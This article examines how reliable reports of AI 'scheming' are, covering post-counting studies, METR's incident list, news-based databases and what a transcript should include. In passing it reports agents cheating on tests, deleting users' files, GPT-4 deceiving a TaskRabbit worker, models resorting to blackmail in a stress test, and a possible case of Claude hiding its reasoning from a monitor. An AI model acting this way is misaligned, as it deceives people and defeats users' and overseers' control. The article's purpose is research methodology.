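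The MHRA can do more to check its reports, however. People who send in a Yellow Card give their contact details, so the regulator can ask them questions and, with their permission, approach their doctor. The regulator also asks for the brand of the medicine and, for vaccines, the batch number, whereas a post on X may include only a product name such as "Claude". Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked into the background of some incidents, but mention contacting posters only as a further step that some uses of the data may require.

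The MHRA can also compare reports with the number of people who took a medicine. By the end of March 2021, Britain had given about 20 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine and the MHRA had received 79 reports of blood clots with low platelet counts, or roughly four per million doses. Nobody outside the AI companies can do the same calculation for the 319 incidents, because the number of conversations and agent tasks in that month isn't public. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they would need this number to estimate how prone models are to scheming.

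Without knowing the total number of conversations, commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the same study. Common Dreams (2026) reported that chatbots "are increasingly going rogue", although the study had measured only a rise in reports. Bordoloi (2026), in an opinion column, divided the study's 698 scheming incidents by about 180,000 posts and concluded that AI systems show no scheming 99.61% of the time. But a language model had already picked out those 183,420 posts as possible reports of misbehaviour. People rarely post a screenshot of an agent doing what they asked, so the true rate per conversation could be thousands of times lower than Bordoloi's 0.39%.

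### What fakes do to the trend

False reports don't necessarily distort a trend. If 30% of the reports are false in both months, the number of genuine ones still rises 4.9-fold, from about 46 to 223. The trend changes only if the share of false reports does:

genuine rise = 4.9 × (1 − false share in the last month) / (1 − false share in the first month)

| False reports in the first month | False reports in the last month | Rise in genuine incidents |
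| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 30% | 4.9-fold |
| 10% | 40% | 3.3-fold |
| 40% | 10% | 7.4-fold |
| 10% | 82% | None |

Fake reports alone are unlikely to explain the rise. The share of false reports may have grown, because OpenClaw and Moltbook became famous in early 2026 and gave people more reason to invent stories about agents. But if 10% of the first month's reports were false, 82% of the last month's would have to be false for there to have been no real increase.

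Growth in the use of agents is a more likely explanation for the rise in incidents. If people gave agents five times as much work in February as in October, incidents would rise about fivefold even if the agents behaved exactly as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues estimate by regression that incidents grew about 47% a month, or about 27% a month after adjusting for public attention, measured by the number of scheming-related posts and negative posts about AI. But those posts measure how much people talk about AI, and use could have grown much faster. The researchers list wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting as possible causes.

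The team now runs an ongoing count called the Loss of Control Observatory. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported its finding that incidents almost doubled between June and July. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) puts the counts at 158 and 306. July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, almost the same as the 10.0 in the last month of the original study. If the Observatory's method hasn't changed, incidents returned to their late-winter level in July after a quiet June. Sina also gives a total of 1,664 incidents for 2026. If that total runs to the end of July, January to May averaged 240 incidents a month, well above June.

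### Why named models are harder to compare

If people attribute an incident to the wrong model, the total stays the same, but one model's count goes up and another's goes down. Suppose model A causes 60 incidents and the less famous model B causes 20. If people blame A for ten of B's incidents, the list will show 70 for A and 10 for B, and A will seem to cause seven times as many incidents as B instead of three times as many.

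Such mistakes probably don't cancel out. A forger who wants attention will choose a famous name, and a reseller is more likely to pass off a cheap model as Claude than Claude as a cheap model. Opus 4.6 was also instructed to list the models "mentioned or shown" in a post, or to write "Unknown". That field doesn't distinguish the model that misbehaved from one that the post only mentions. In one incident, for example, Claude Code reportedly tricked Gemini into transcribing a video, so the field could contain both names.

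The search favoured some models because its published terms include "Claude", "Opus", "Sonnet" and "Haiku" but not "Kimi", "GLM" or "MiniMax". It would have missed a post reading "Kimi wiped my drive" unless the post also contained a term such as "AI" or "agentic". According to Eastern Eye (2026), most of the people who reported this year's incidents were software developers using AI at work. A model popular for programming will therefore appear more often than one used for homework or companionship.

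The MHRA warned against using Yellow Card reports to compare the safety of different COVID-19 vaccines, even though it had contact details, batch numbers and dose counts, because many things affect whether people report a reaction. Counting posts is a much weaker basis for comparing AI models. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't attempt this comparison, and they state that their method can't determine how prone different models are to scheming.

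### Lists that depend on disclosure

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) has far better sources. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention.

| Source | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

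For the 18 cases from its own tests, METR knew which model it was running and had the transcripts. For the 24 public cases, the company that made the model identified it. This almost rules out forged screenshots and dishonest resellers. But METR chose the 18 because they were interesting, out of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, so they don't show how often agents cheat. METR also notes that incidents are often hard to grade because companies publish very little about them.

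Researchers also can't use the list to compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which METR first collected the incidents, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, and Google and Meta supplied none, most likely because Anthropic publishes more about its models' failures. A company could look better on such a list by disclosing less. METR also accepts that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or undetected.

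News-based lists have a different weakness, which is that they can repeat another list's errors. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor finds incidents in news coverage. In August it added an entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), based on reports of the Observatory's July count. A fake screenshot on X could therefore be included in the Observatory's total, which could then appear in a newspaper article and later in an OECD entry. A reader who found the claim in all three places might think three sources had confirmed it.

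The volunteer-run AI Incident Database has a page for the general label *AI agent systems*. One entry there is about a Chinese state-linked group that reportedly used Claude Code for espionage. The entry's title includes the name of Anthropic's product but not the version of Claude that ran in it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that such databases don't systematically record what an investigator needs to find an incident's cause. They depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning.

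A better record would separate the poster's claim from what someone has confirmed. An entry could read "poster's claim: Claude Opus 5.5; confirmed: Anthropic, by share link; version: unknown". Researchers could then count the incident in a total for Anthropic's models but leave it out of a comparison between versions.

### The dispute over anecdotes

Researchers who know which model produced a transcript can still misinterpret it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Nobody doubted that she had made the signs, but researchers hadn't worked out how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found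 that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in a well-known story about GPT-4, which posed as a blind person to get a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The prompts and the transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie. Summerfield and colleagues recommend publishing such examples with details of how often and under what circumstances the behaviour occurred.

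Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* collected responses to the critics. Some researchers argued that shocking examples show what a model can do, even if they don't show what it usually does. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that a study in which models resorted to blackmail was clearly presented as a stress test, and that researchers weren't necessarily to blame when others misread it. Sören Mindermann, who also worked on that study, agreed that the field needs better experimental design but thought that it also needs quicker, less rigorous work because models change so fast. José Orallo of Cambridge University sided with the critics, saying researchers should ask how likely a behaviour is and what makes it more likely.

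One genuine transcript of a model threatening a user is enough to disprove a company's claim that the model never does so, but selected transcripts can't show how often it happens, however many there are. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. Spectators can't tell whether the player is cheating or mistaken until they see whether it keeps happening.

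Posts from X avoid one criticism of laboratory studies, since no researcher designed the situation to produce bad behaviour. But someone reading a screenshot often doesn't know the model or the full prompt, as laboratory researchers do. Many reports together can support a general claim even when each one is doubtful. If 20 people independently report that an agent deleted their files, and each report has a 50% chance of being false, the chance that all 20 are false is about one in a million. Reports that copy one another provide much less assurance.

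Claims about new kinds of behaviour don't have this protection, because they may rest on a single post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe possible evidence that Claude tried to hide its reasoning from a second model that summarised it for the user. They show one screenshot, which they acknowledge they couldn't verify. The screenshot could justify an experiment, but it isn't enough to establish that the behaviour exists.

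### What to publish with a transcript

According to The Decoder (2026), METR wants investigations of misbehaving agents to establish which models were involved, what conditions they were operating under, and which safeguards were active. A person posting a transcript can supply much of this if they save it at the time.

1. The whole conversation, as text and as a share link, with a copy in an independent web archive. If part of it is private, the poster should mark where they removed something and describe what it was.
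2. The model's name and where the poster saw it, the date and time, and the service and mode they used. A customer of a reseller should name the reseller. An API user should keep the complete record of the reply, including the request number.
3. Everything else that may have influenced the answer, such as standing instructions, memory, attached files and connected tools. For an agent, this includes its personality and memory files and a log of which models it called.
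4. The number of times the poster asked, and the answers they discarded. A threat on the first try is much stronger evidence of a common problem than a threat on the two-hundredth.
5. Any changes to the text, including translation and corrected spelling.
6. The result of asking again in new chats, including the failures. If two of 20 new chats produce a similar reply, the true rate under those conditions is probably between about 1% and 32%.

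Professional researchers sometimes don't name the model they tested. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 test runs and gives the agent's system message, its set-up and two example tasks, but it calls the two companies whose models were tested "A" and "B". Readers can judge whether the test was fair but can't repeat it on the same models. Viral screenshots, by contrast, usually name a model but leave out the conditions it ran under.

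Most of the list fits into a short caption, such as this invented one: "Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude app, 3 December 2026, 14:10 UTC. No standing instructions, memory or files; web search off. First answer, unedited. The link opens the full conversation. I asked again in 20 new chats and got two similar replies." The poster could still be lying. But Anthropic could check the model and settings against its records, and anyone with access to the same version could repeat the 20 chats.
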